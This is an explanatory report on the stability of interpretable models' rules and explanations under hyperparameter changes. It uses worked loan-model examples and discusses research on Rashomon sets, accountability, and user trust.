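# Stability of learned explanations under changes in hyperparameters

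## Interpretable models, their concepts and rules, and the settings chosen before training

An *interpretable model* is a machine-learning model whose parts can serve as the explanation of its predictions. These parts are the tests along each branch in a decision tree, the coefficients in a linear model, and, in some newer designs, written rules about properties that a person can name. Training produces them from data, under settings chosen beforehand called hyperparameters, such as the number of rules allowed. Retraining with a different setting can produce a model that is just as accurate but has quite different rules. The stability of learned explanations under changes in hyperparameters is the extent to which the readable parts stay the same when only a hyperparameter changes.

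A *concept* is a property a person can name, such as "red" or "food is bad", that the model uses as an intermediate step between the raw input and the prediction. A *rule* pairs a condition on concepts or input variables (the columns of the data) with the prediction that follows when the condition is met. A model's *rulebook* is the full set of rules it has learned and may use.

### A loan model with two rulebooks

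A hypothetical lender uses a model to predict whether an applicant will repay, based on four yes/no concepts: steady income, savings, home ownership, and a missed payment in the past year. The lender tests the model on 100 past applicants it kept out of training, who fall into six groups.

| Steady income | Savings | Owns home | Missed payment | Applicants | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | 20 | 18 |
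| yes | yes | no | no | 20 | 18 |
| no | no | yes | no | 10 | 9 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 10 | 9 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 20 | 2 |
| no | no | no | no | 20 | 2 |

Suppose everyone has either both a steady income and savings or neither, and the training data follow the same pattern. The lender trains the model twice on the same data, changing only the number of rules it may learn. Each model approves applicants who satisfy at least one of its rules and refuses everyone else.

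| Rules allowed | Conditions for approval |
|---|---|
| Two | steady income and no missed payment |
| | owns home |
| Four | savings, owns home, no missed payment |
| | savings, no home, no missed payment |
| | no savings, owns home, no missed payment |
| | no savings, owns home, missed payment |

Both models approve the 60 applicants in the top four rows of the data and refuse the other 40. Of those approved, 54 repaid, and 36 of those refused did not, so each model classifies 90 of the 100 applicants correctly.

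Both models approve an applicant with a steady income, savings, no home and no missed payments, but for different reasons. The two-rule model relies on income and a clean record, while the four-rule model relies on savings, a clean record and, oddly, not owning a home. Income plays no part in the second approval. If the applicant lost their job but kept their savings, the two-rule model would refuse them and the four-rule model would still approve them. None of the 100 past applicants has that combination, so the difference does not affect the measured accuracy.

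### Families of interpretable models

A decision tree passes each case through a sequence of tests. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule that joins its tests with "and" and predicts the leaf's class. A rule set is an unordered collection of such rules. A rule list orders them and applies the first one that matches, so the meaning of a rule depends on the rules above it. In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) study trees, rule sets and linear models together, as classifiers widely accepted as readable.

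Those models suit tabular data. In images and text, a single pixel or word means little, so a *concept bottleneck model* works in two stages. A neural network called the concept encoder first turns the raw input into concepts, such as a probability of 0.8 that an object is red. A task predictor then maps the concepts to a class such as "apple". If the task predictor is a linear layer, a person can inspect its coefficients. If it is another neural network, a person can switch a concept on or off and see the effect on one case, but cannot tell from this how the model behaves in general.

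Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, designed a model without that limit. It learns a rulebook in which every rule gives each concept one of three roles: it must be true, it must be false, or it is irrelevant. For each input a further neural network, the *selector*, distributes weight over the rules. The model evaluates the rules on the concepts and adds up the results according to the weights. For the loan example this would read

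p(approve | x) = Σⱼ wⱼ(x) · rⱼ(c)

where wⱼ(x) is the selector's weight on rule j for applicant x, and rⱼ(c) is 1 if rule j holds for the applicant's concepts c and 0 if it does not. Suppose the two-rule loan model worked this way and met a home owner without a steady income. The home rule holds and the income rule does not. With weights of 0.7 on the home rule and 0.3 on the income rule, the probability of approval is 0.7. On restaurant reviews, one of the rules that the model of Debot and colleagues learned classes a review as negative when food, ambience and noise all lack the label "good".

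In all these families people define the concepts or variables in advance, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* learns its own. It is a network that rewrites another network's activations, the numbers passed between that network's layers, as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a *learned feature*, which people try to name afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is active. A sparse autoencoder is a borderline case of an interpretable model, since the network it describes remains unreadable. But people read its dictionary as the explanation, and the dictionary is learned under settings such as its size, so the same question about stability arises.

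### Hyperparameters and how people choose them

A *hyperparameter* is a setting chosen before training rather than learned from the data. Examples are the number of rules, the size of a dictionary, and the smallest number of cases at which a tree learner may still split a node. Models that select rules often have a *temperature*. The model divides its scores by this number before applying a softmax, which turns them into weights that sum to one. The lower the temperature, the more of the weight goes to the top-scoring rule instead of being spread across the others. In a *sweep*, a researcher trains the same model repeatedly, changing the value of one hyperparameter each time.

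Developers usually choose a value by validation accuracy. They train a model at each of several values, measure its accuracy on data kept out of training, and keep the most accurate one. Guidotti and Ruggieri describe this selection as a typical part of the design process. It doesn't require anyone to read the models' rules. In the loan example, the models tie on accuracy, so whatever breaks the tie, perhaps only the order in which the lender tried the values, also determines whether the explanation applicants receive cites their income or their savings.

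In practice, different settings can produce nearly equal error. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) varies five settings in a forecasting model whose explanation is based on gates that open or close. For four of the five, the error stayed within about 3% of its default value on all three datasets. Changing three of those four still shifted the share of open gates modestly. The explanation also remained highly faithful to the forecast. Neither measure shows whether the same gates stayed open, which structural stability would require.

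Debot and colleagues chose most settings by validation accuracy, or by training accuracy where they had no validation set. They also considered the learned rules when choosing the size of the rulebook and two other settings of their own model. This is better than ignoring the rules, but it doesn't show whether a neighbouring setting would have produced the same rulebook.

### What can change between two explanations

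Researchers use "stability" to mean resistance to changes in at least four things: the hyperparameters, the random seed, the training data, and the input being explained. This report is about hyperparameters. Much of the literature is about the other three, and its results may not hold for hyperparameters.

Stability under changes in the training data has been studied the longest. Turney (1995), in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, defined stability as how repeatable a learner's results are across different batches of data from the same process. Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, grew a tree from 106 records of a medical dataset, then added a single record and grew it again. The new tree had nearly twice as many decision nodes, and only one path from root to leaf stayed the same. *Average Sensitivity of Decision Tree Learning* (2023) likewise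 calls a tree learner stable when small changes to the training data leave the tree largely unchanged. Guidotti and Ruggieri varied the data and its pre-processing, and left the learning algorithms at their default settings in all but one experiment.

A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as a neural network's starting weights. It is set before training, so it could be called a hyperparameter, but nobody has a reason in advance to prefer one seed to another, whereas the number of rules changes what the model can express. Debot and colleagues trained with three seeds and got the same rules each time on a task of adding two handwritten digits. Unlike judging loan applications, that task has a known correct set of rules to converge on.

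Explanations are stable under changes in the input if similar applicants receive similar explanations from the same model. Guidotti and Ruggieri mention early work on this by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who call it robustness.

The effect of a hyperparameter is easiest to isolate when training involves no randomness. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The study used 100 random splits of the patients and, within each split, 100 strengths of regularisation, the penalty that keeps coefficients small. This model has a single best solution for given data and a given strength, so fits within a split differ only because of the strength. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in mean accuracy by 0.21 percentage points, yet they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2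 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models.

Neural models seldom allow such a clean comparison. A rulebook with room for fifteen rules needs more random starting values than one with room for five, so the same seed no longer gives the same start. A sweep with one seed per setting therefore mixes the effect of the setting with the effect of the random start. Training each setting with several seeds at least lets a researcher compare how much the explanations differ between settings with how much they differ between seeds at the same setting.

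Bensmail's rankings came from SHAP and LIME, tools that estimate how much each input variable contributed to a trained model's prediction. These tools have settings too, and some have randomness. LIME samples random perturbations of the input, so its output can vary even for a fixed model, while SHAP applied to logistic regression always returns the same answer. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists a metric called "Hyperparameter Sensitivity", which is usually measured by running the tool on the same input under different settings and comparing the explanations. The name can be confusing, because the metric varies the tool's settings while the model stays fixed. Going from two rules to four in the loan model changes the model itself, and people read its rules directly, without an explanation tool.

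### Structural and predictive stability

*Structural stability* is how similar the rules or concepts of two trained models are. *Predictive stability* is how far the two models give the same predictions, whatever their rules. The terminology is not settled. Dwyer and Holte call these "structural" and "semantic" stability, while Guidotti and Ruggieri use "intensional" and "extensional". Turney, however, uses "intension" for what a classifier would predict across all conceivable inputs, which is predictive stability in a broad sense.

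The two loan models agree on all 100 past applicants but have no rule in common, so predictive stability can be perfect even when there is no structural stability. The level of agreement depends on which applicants are considered. The four yes/no concepts allow 16 combinations, and the models agree on 12 of them, including all six found among past applicants. Turney preferred to measure agreement with every combination equally likely, because variables that are correlated in ordinary data, as income and savings are here, hide the disagreement. A lender who expects future applicants to resemble past ones might reasonably measure agreement on past applicants alone.

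Two rulebooks can also agree on all 16 combinations while their written rules differ. Suppose three rules replace the two-rule rulebook: approve anyone with a steady income and no missed payment, approve a home owner without a steady income, and approve a home owner with a missed payment. These approve exactly the same applicants as the two rules, but only the income rule appears in both rulebooks. Turney regarded such differences as superficial and took them as a reason to disregard written form. Guidotti and Ruggieri, by contrast, hold that measures for interpretable models have to address the written form, because people encounter the model through it. Turney's position is easy to accept when someone can verify that the rulebooks are equivalent, as they can with 16 combinations. But the bird-species data that Debot and colleagues used have 112 concepts, and nobody will check 2¹¹² combinations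 by hand. A reader with two long rulebooks has to make sense of two explanations, even if they are logically equivalent.

Conversely, models with the same rules can make different predictions only if they have some part outside the rulebook. In the earlier example, the selector put 0.7 on the home rule for the home owner without a steady income. If the lender retrains and the rulebook comes out identical, but the selector now puts 0.3 on the home rule and 0.7 on the income rule, the probability of approval drops from 0.7 to 0.3 and the lender refuses the loan. Debot and colleagues proved that a selector can produce any prediction for any input, given one rule that always holds, one that requires every concept to be true and one that requires every concept to be false. Two models with that rulebook could therefore disagree on every case. Debot and colleagues recognise that the selector alone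 would then determine the predictions, so they add a training term that pulls each rule towards the concepts of the positive cases for which the selector picks it.

Dwyer and Holte state that structural stability is sufficient for predictive stability. This is true for decision trees under their measure, because they count a case as structurally stable only if both trees apply the same tests to it and predict the same class. The claim does not extend to models that, unlike trees, have a selector between the rule and the outcome.

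In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to train eight neural networks with different seeds on each of two control tasks. Liu then extracted condition–action rules from logs of the networks' actions. The rule sets overlapped at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but on fresh states the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which Liu could not distinguish from chance. Only the seed varied. The extracted rules played no part in the networks' choices, so a gap between rule overlap and agreement on actions is less surprising than it would be in a model that predicts through its own rules.

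## Why stability is asked of interpretable models, and what instability does to trust

People read a model's rules to learn how it decides or what predicts the outcome in the population the data describe. If retraining with different hyperparameters gives different rules with the same accuracy, their conclusions about the population become doubtful, though what they learned about the original model is still true.

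### Claims about the model and claims about the data

The two-rule loan model approves anyone with a steady income and no missed payment. Anyone can confirm this by reading the rule and running applicants through the model, and it stays true after the lender trains a four-rule model that uses savings instead of income. But the four-rule model casts doubt on the claim that a steady income distinguishes applicants who repay. Income and savings always go together in the lender's data, so the data support savings just as well.

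*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a general form of the problem. Let o stand for everything on record, including the outcomes, and z for a hidden attribute or mechanism that might explain it. The records have a distribution p(o). A proposed explanation adds a distribution q(z | o) for how the hidden part relates to the recorded part, and together they give

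p_q(o, z) = p(o) · q(z | o)

Summing this over all values of z gives p(o) for any q. Two incompatible explanations can therefore imply exactly the same records, so we couldn't choose between them by collecting more records of the same kind, even if we learned p(o) perfectly. A regulariser may make training settle on one model, but that is not evidence that the model is right. In the loan example, the limit on the number of rules likewise determines which rulebook the lender gets without adding any evidence that it is correct.

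The lender's problem is easier to fix because income and savings are both recorded. Data on people with a steady income but no savings could separate the two. If nobody has recorded a mechanism, it may be unclear what data to collect.

Fields such as genomics and materials discovery already use model explanations for scientific inquiry. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx et al., 2022) distinguishes the explanation of a fitted model from the "true explanation", which belongs to the unknown model that generated the data. When several models are near-optimal, according to the paper, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process it approximates.

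### The statistical argument

*Stability* (Yu, 2013) starts from the reproducibility of scientific findings. Many findings now depend on statistical analysis of data with thousands of variables, and Yu argues that they should at least survive "reasonable" changes to the data and the model. Stability in this sense is always relative to an aim and a particular kind of change, so a researcher has to state both.

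Yu's main example comes from brain imaging. Volunteers watched film clips in a scanner, and a linear model predicted the activity of each voxel, a cube of brain tissue about a millimetre wide, from thousands of visual filters. Each filter responds to a certain location, frequency and orientation in the image. The researchers fitted the models with the lasso, a form of regression whose penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and interpreted the remaining filters as what drives the voxel's activity. The experimenter decided how long to scan each volunteer, and Yu argues that the list of filters should not depend on whether the scan lasted two hours or ten minutes less.

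The usual way to set the strength of the lasso's penalty is cross-validation, which holds out one part of the data after another and picks the strength with the lowest prediction error. Yu calls the resulting models too unstable for scientific interpretation. With a co-author, Lim, Yu proposed a criterion that also takes stability into account. It uses V fits, each of which leaves out a different block of the data, and measures how far their fitted values scatter around the average:

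ES(τ) = (1/V) Σᵥ ‖Xβᵥ(τ) − m(τ)‖² / ‖m(τ)‖²

Here Xβᵥ(τ) are the fitted values of fit v, m(τ) is their average over all the fits, and τ is the total size of the coefficients, which shrinks as the penalty grows. The criterion picks the τ with the least scatter, but never a larger one than cross-validation would choose. Across 2,088 voxels, this cut the average number of selected filters from 58.8 to 24.3, while the average correlation between predicted and observed brain activity fell only from 0.506 to 0.499. Choosing the hyperparameter by accuracy alone had more than doubled the length of the explanation and barely improved prediction. However, the formula compares fitted values, so it measures predictive stability under changes in the data. A low value doesn't guarantee that the same filters would be selected again.

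Yu acknowledges that demanding stability makes conclusions more cautious, since a small effect may disappear when part of the data is missing, but considers this acceptable and perhaps desirable in a scientific environment of "over-claims". True findings can also be lost through instability. *Stabilized Nearest Neighbor Classifier and Its Statistical Properties* (2014) points out that a correct conclusion from an unstable method may fail to replicate, and other scientists may then wrongly discredit it.

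Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, built this into a framework with three principles. Predictability means checking a model against data it has not seen, computability means that the analysis is feasible to run, and stability means that the result survives the judgement calls made along the way. They write the result of interest as T(D, λ), where D is the data and λ is the model together with its settings. One of their own examples is the set of variables that the lasso selects at penalty λ, so the framework covers hyperparameters explicitly. The analyst

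- chooses the alternative data and settings to try, and justifies them
- discards every model whose prediction error is above a threshold
- computes T for all the models that remain
- reports how T varies, for example as the share of models that select each variable.

Yu and Kumbier recommend interpreting only what is stable across choices that the analyst has no principled way to decide between. The lender could apply this to the two loan models, which both pass the threshold. Both use home ownership and missed payments, but one also uses income and the other uses savings instead. The lender could then report that home ownership and missed payments carry information about repayment, and leave open whether income or savings does.

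According to *Veridical Data Science for Medical Foundation Models* (2024), earlier biomedical applications of the veridical data science framework showed that changing analysts' decisions may cause about as much variation as resampling the data. These decisions include many besides hyperparameters, such as how to clean the data, so the comparison doesn't show how much hyperparameters contribute.

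The argument's weak point is deciding which changes count as "reasonable". Nobody expects a one-rule model to resemble a fifty-rule model, but a lender that compares only nearly identical settings will find excellent stability. Yu and Kumbier concede that the choice of changes is subjective, but reply that traditional statistics also depends on choosing a probability model, often with little justification. They propose publishing a written justification for each change so that others can dispute it. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (2025) keeps this requirement and adds that analysts should run stability checks as often as their resources allow.

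### Accountability

Guidotti and Ruggieri argue that stability matters because an institution has to answer for its model. They define accountability as the ability to give a satisfactory answer to an external oversight agent, which for a lender might be a financial regulator. The regulator can read the two-rule model and see which rules produce a decision. But if the regulator asks why the lender refuses people on these grounds, saying that the lender allowed the model two rules would be a poor answer.

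They therefore ask for a *stability impact assessment* alongside the usual test of accuracy. Before deployment, the analyst should find out how sensitive the model's readable form is to changes in data collection, variable selection, case selection and model selection. They count an algorithm's parameters as part of model selection, so the assessment should include hyperparameters. Their own experiments hardly covered these, and they describe a parameter search as a further loop to add to the procedure.

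As they describe it, the assessment consists of analysing how measures such as the number of rules vary across design choices, with no pass mark. A lender with an unstable model could still give the regulator a reasonable answer if it had found both loan rulebooks, knew they were equally accurate, and had a reason to prefer one, such as its staff being able to explain it to applicants. Accountability in this sense requires the lender to know about the variation, but not to remove it.

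### Stability as a minimum requirement

In *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction*, Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2020) name simplicity, stability and predictivity as minimum requirements for an interpretable model. They designed SIRUS, a rule-learning algorithm, to meet all three. A simple model needs few operations to reach a prediction, which for a rule learner means few rules. To be predictive, a model must be nearly as accurate as the best black box, because a model that misses patterns in the data misleads its readers. For stability, they follow Yu in arguing that conclusions must be robust to small changes in the data to be meaningful. They regard instability as a symptom of "partial and arbitrary" modelling.

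The motivating case is manufacturing, where production involves complex physical and chemical processes and a change to a production line has deep, long-term consequences. Engineers want to learn from a model how the inputs affect the output, so that they can direct their physical analysis. If a slightly different dataset would have pointed them to another part of the process, the model's rules are a poor guide for that analysis.

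An auditor checking whether a lender's decision tree uses applicants' postcodes can read the deployed tree, even if retraining would produce a different one. If the tree doesn't test postcodes, the auditor has an answer. Whether an interpretable model must be stable thus depends on what people want to learn from it. For Bénard and colleagues' engineers, it plainly must be. The argument for stability concerns changes in the data, and it extends to hyperparameters only if one accepts Yu and Kumbier's view that a defensible change of setting is as fair a test as a defensible change of sample.

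### What people lose when the rules change

A domain expert who reviews a rulebook approves particular rules. Suppose a credit officer has approved the two-rule loan model. Neither of its rules appears in the four-rule model, so the officer has to review the new rules from scratch, including whether it makes sense for a rule to require that the applicant does not own a home. This review is necessary even though both models make the same decision for each of the 100 past applicants, because part of the officer's job is to catch rules that would go wrong on applicants unlike those in the data.

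A finding before deployment that no rule penalises people for changing jobs applies only to the trained model that was reviewed. If the developers then adjust a hyperparameter to gain half a percentage point of accuracy, the lender deploys rules that nobody has checked. Developers can avoid this by settling the hyperparameters before the review. Periodic retraining brings the problem back, unless the rules are stable enough for reviewers to check only what has changed.

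*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) reports that advocates expect explanations to help people navigate the rules that govern their lives and recognise when to contest a decision. Suppose both loan models reject an applicant who has no steady income, no savings, no home and no missed payments. Using the two-rule model, the lender can truthfully say that a steady income would have changed the decision. The applicant finds a job and applies again, still without savings or a home, but by now the lender has retrained the model with four rules. The new model also rejects the application, because only savings or a home would change its decision. The applicant is worse off for relying on the first explanation, even though it was correct when the lender gave it.

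Staff who work with a model also develop a sense of when it is right and when to overrule it. A clerk who has learned that the system relies on income will misjudge the four-rule model, which does not use income.

### Equally accurate models and individual decisions

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often a person would receive different reasons from equally good models. They trained logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network on two credit datasets and one car insurance dataset. For each dataset, they trained 1,224 models (408 combinations of model type and hyperparameters, with three seeds each) and kept the best 3%, or 36 models. They also trained the best combination 100 times, changing only the seed.

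They then explained the predictions for 1,000 people with Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction, over all subsets of the other variables, when a variable's actual value replaces a reference value. The table shows how often the reasons for the same person's prediction differed between two models from the same set. The top three reasons differ if the three largest Shapley values belong to different variables or have different signs. A top-five reason reverses if a variable among the five largest in either explanation raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other.

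| Dataset | Top three differ, 36 best models | Top three differ, seed only | Top-five reason reverses, 36 best models | Top-five reason reverses, seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 79.4% | 51.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 59.9% | 35.6% | 29.0% | 10.4% |
| Safe Driver | 76.6% | 43.4% | 23.6% | 0.6% |

These figures use a sample of other people as the reference. With the average applicant as the reference, most were higher.

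The gap between the 36 best models and the seed-only models can't be attributed to hyperparameters alone. The 36 models could also differ in type, and the seed in that part of the study determined which cases went into training as well as the random start. The study does show that explanations can differ a great deal between models of nearly equal accuracy, even when only the seed changes.

The models' decisions varied much less than their explanations. With the threshold set to accept half the applicants, two models disagreed on whether to accept someone in 4.35% to 12.7% of cases. A lender could not reliably find the applicants with inconsistent explanations by looking for disagreement among predictions. On two of the datasets, disagreement in predicted risk had almost no correlation with agreement between explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, the correlation was between −0.34 and −0.58,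 so applicants whose predicted risk varied more tended to have less consistent explanations.

For linear models, Brunet and colleagues derived when a reason can reverse. They considered ridge regression, which adds a penalty α on squared coefficients, and all models whose loss is within a margin ε of the best. If the variables are independent, the coefficient of variable k can lie anywhere within

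± √( ε / (mean of xₖ² + α) )

of its best value. The variable's contribution for a given applicant is its coefficient times the applicant's value, so the contribution changes sign when the coefficient does. With a standardised variable, no penalty and a margin of 0.01, the range is ±0.1. A variable whose best coefficient is 0.05 can then count in an applicant's favour in one near-best model and against the same applicant in another. Correlation widens the range. If two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.95, it is about three times as wide, and for income and savings, which always coincide in the loan data, an unpenalised model could shift any amount of weight from one to the other.

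Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, report a similar effect in text. They trained a French language model 200 times to separate news from opinion articles, changing only the seed, and kept the 100 most accurate models, whose accuracies did not differ significantly. They then scored the relevance of each word in texts that all 100 models classified alike. For one 51-word text, they compared each model's seven most relevant words. When training had adjusted only the final classification layer, the top sevens of all 100 models included just ten different words. When training had adjusted the whole network, most words in the text were in the top seven for at least some models. They argue that if explanations were spread evenly over all possibilities, picking any one would be completely arbitrary.

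A credit applicant can't see this instability. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) points out that once a lender has picked a model, everyone's credit score is fixed, and scores vary only across the distribution of models the lender might have picked. The same is true of the reasons given for a score. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) treats the selection of one model among many solutions as an arbitrary step with legal as well as technical consequences. If the reason is true of the deployed model, the lender has not lied, but the applicant could still object that the lender cannot say why that model, with its reasons, should decide the case when another was just as accurate.

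Almost all of this evidence concerns explanations that a separate method computes for a trained model. It still applies in part to interpretable models, because the differences Brunet and colleagues found come from the models themselves. They used the same samples for every model, so identical models would have received identical explanations. Their results don't measure how often written rules differ, since two rulebooks can be worded differently and still have the same Shapley values.

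### Evidence on people's trust

Several papers assume that unstable explanations reduce trust. Smith and Zaiane (2026), in *Enhancing Stability in Rule-Based Post-Hoc Explanations*, start from the premise that people can trust an explanation only if it stays much the same when repeated. Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, write that contradictory rules for neighbouring cases undermine users' trust. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) predicts that periodic retraining will also undermine trust. These assumptions are plausible, but the papers evaluate their methods by measuring explanations on datasets, which cannot show how people react.

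The closest experiment with people concerns changes in a system's errors. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call an update compatible if it fits users' experience with the previous version. An update can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes on cases where users had learned to rely on the system. Participants worked with an AI system over many rounds on the CAJA platform, and the system changed at round 75. When the update violated the mental model participants had formed, person and system performed worse together, according to Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*.

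On three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues also found that standard training does not produce compatible updates. Adding a penalty for new errors made updates more compatible. According to Microsoft, developers can often get a more compatible update without a significant loss of accuracy. Where they can't, users will need explanations of how the model has changed. An interpretable model makes this easier because a developer can list the rules that were added and removed, provided that most stayed the same.

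This experiment gives only indirect support to the claim that unstable rules damage trust. It measured performance, and trust can fall without performance falling. It also changed where the system made mistakes, whereas the two loan models make the same mistakes on all 100 past applicants. On applicants like these, the switch from two rules to four would therefore count as fully compatible. A clerk who sees only the decisions wouldn't notice the switch, but one who reads the rules might be confused or lose confidence, and the experiment doesn't show which.

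A direct test would hold the predictions fixed, show participants rulebooks trained at different settings, and measure both their trust and their ability to anticipate the model's decisions. No published experiment appears to have done this with hyperparameters. Guidotti and Ruggieri leave tests with users to future work, and Brunet and colleagues only ask readers how they would feel if a trivially different model had given the opposite reason for refusing them a loan. They also suggest comparing models with human decision-makers, whose decisions and stated reasons also vary arbitrarily.

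Even a clear drop in trust could be justified or mistaken, depending on which belief weakened. Someone who believed that income drives repayment and becomes less sure after seeing the four-rule model has responded correctly to the evidence, but they would be wrong to stop believing that the two-rule model uses income.

### Objections to the criterion

A model that approves everyone is perfectly stable, because no change of data, seed or hyperparameter will alter its single rule. It is right about 58 of the lender's 100 applicants, the number who repaid, against 90 for the two loan models. This is why Yu and Kumbier discard inaccurate models before they look at stability, and why Bénard and colleagues list predictivity as a separate requirement. Filtering by accuracy excludes such a model, but it makes the verdict on stability depend on the accuracy threshold. A loose threshold lets in poor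 models, which may have little in common with the good ones, while a very strict one may leave a single model with nothing to compare it to. Yu and Kumbier suggest several possible thresholds, such as an accepted baseline in the field or similarity to the most accurate model, and leave the choice to the analyst.

A stable rule can also be false. Suppose the rule learner breaks ties by column order, and savings come before income in the lender's table. The learner will then prefer savings at every setting and with every seed, even if it is income that enables people to repay. All the models in a sweep learn from the same data, so a flaw in the data can also produce the same false rule in all of them. Defenders of the criterion accept this. Yu and Kumbier call their principles minimum requirements, which can rule out conclusions without proving those that remain. To find out whether the stable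 rule is true, the lender needs different data, an experiment or knowledge of how borrowers behave.

Other critics would say that variation is useful information and should not be suppressed. If many good models exist, a procedure that always returns the same one hides the others. Brunet and colleagues describe related work by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, who measure the least and the most that good models in a class depend on each variable, and by Dong and Rudin, who map how these dependences trade off between variables. Marx et al. replace the single explanation with a set built to contain the true explanation with high probability. A lender who saw both loan rulebooks would learn that income and savings are interchangeable in its data, which neither rulebook shows alone. The lender could also choose between them, for example by picking the rules that applicants find easier to act on.

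This argument is strong for an analyst, and it fits Yu and Kumbier's approach, which also needs several models and reports what they share. It is less helpful to an applicant, who wants to know why the lender said no, because reasons drawn from models the lender did not use don't explain that decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* notes that giving applicants a large and varied set of explanations of the deployed model would eventually risk revealing the whole model. Many lenders would not accept this risk, although a lender that publishes its rulebook already has.

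Combining several models into an ensemble seems to make explanations more stable. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* reports that explanations of ensembles agree more closely with one another than explanations of single models do. But Guidotti and Ruggieri point out that combined models are widely considered hard to interpret. With an ensemble of ten rulebooks, for example, a person would have to read all ten to see how it decides.

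## Why rules can change while accuracy stays the same

Many datasets allow a large number of models that are about equally accurate but have different rules or coefficients. Training returns one of them, and a hyperparameter can determine which.

### The Rashomon set

Different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. One of Breiman's examples is a linear regression limited to five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and Breiman noted that many of the resulting equations usually fit within 1% of the best one, though each implies that a different set of variables matters.

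Later researchers, including Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, defined the models in question as a set:

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is a model with the lowest error in F, and ε is the margin within which errors count as practically equal. R(ε) is the *Rashomon set*. The lender's two-rule and four-rule models both have an error of 10%, so if F contains all rulebooks of up to four rules, either both are in the set or neither is. If F contains only rulebooks of up to two rules, the four-rule model can't be in the set, however accurate it is. Comparing models across settings therefore requires a class that includes the models from every setting.

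*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that lists the whole set for small decision trees when L includes a penalty for each leaf. The size of the penalty is itself a hyperparameter, and it affects which trees are in the set.

Training usually minimises a sum such as L(f) + λΩ(f), where L is the loss, Ω measures a property such as coefficient size, and λ is a hyperparameter. L hardly varies within the Rashomon set, so which of its models is selected can depend on Ω, and changing λ changes the weight given to Ω. Other hyperparameters have a similar effect by limiting which models the learner can reach.

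Members of the Rashomon set can also make different predictions. *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* (Cavus, Woźnica and Biecek, 2025) studies how hyperparameters contribute to this in six kinds of model, including decision trees. It examines differences in predictions, which don't show whether the rules changed.

*X-hacking* describes how an analyst could also deliberately search through preprocessing steps, model classes and hyperparameters for a model that gives the desired explanation at acceptable accuracy. An honest analyst could have made the same choices, so readers cannot detect the search from the final model alone.

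### A root split that a leaf-size limit forbids

Most decision-tree learners are *greedy*. At each node they choose the test that looks best for the cases there, without considering the tests that will follow, and they never go back to change it. A common measure of the best test is *information gain*, the amount by which a test reduces uncertainty about the outcome. If a share p of the applicants at a node repaid, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

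H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a group of borrowers is 1 when half of them repaid and 0 when all or none did. The gain from a split is the entropy before it minus the average entropy of the resulting groups, weighted by group size.

Suppose the lender grows a tree of at most three leaves from a new set of 100 applicants.

| Past bankruptcy | Missed payment | Steady income | Applicants | Repaid |
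|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 8 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 38 | 31 |
| no | no | no | 11 | 9 |
| no | yes | yes | 23 | 18 |
| no | yes | no | 20 | 4 |

Of the 100 applicants, 62 repaid, so the entropy at the root is 0.958. A test for bankruptcy separates 8 applicants, none of whom repaid, from 92 others, of whom 62 did. Its gain is 0.958 − 0.92 × 0.911 = 0.120. A test for missed payments separates 51 applicants, of whom 22 repaid, from 49 others, of whom 40 did, for a gain of 0.118. A test for steady income gains only 0.055.

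With a minimum leaf size of 5, the learner puts bankruptcy at the root. With a minimum of 10, it uses missed payments instead, because putting bankruptcy at the root would create a leaf with only eight applicants.

| Minimum leaf size | Rule | Applicants | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | past bankruptcy: refuse | 8 | 8 |
| | no bankruptcy, steady income: approve | 61 | 49 |
| | no bankruptcy, no steady income: refuse | 31 | 18 |
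| 10 | no missed payment: approve | 49 | 40 |
| | missed payment, steady income: approve | 31 | 18 |
| | missed payment, no steady income: refuse | 20 | 16 |

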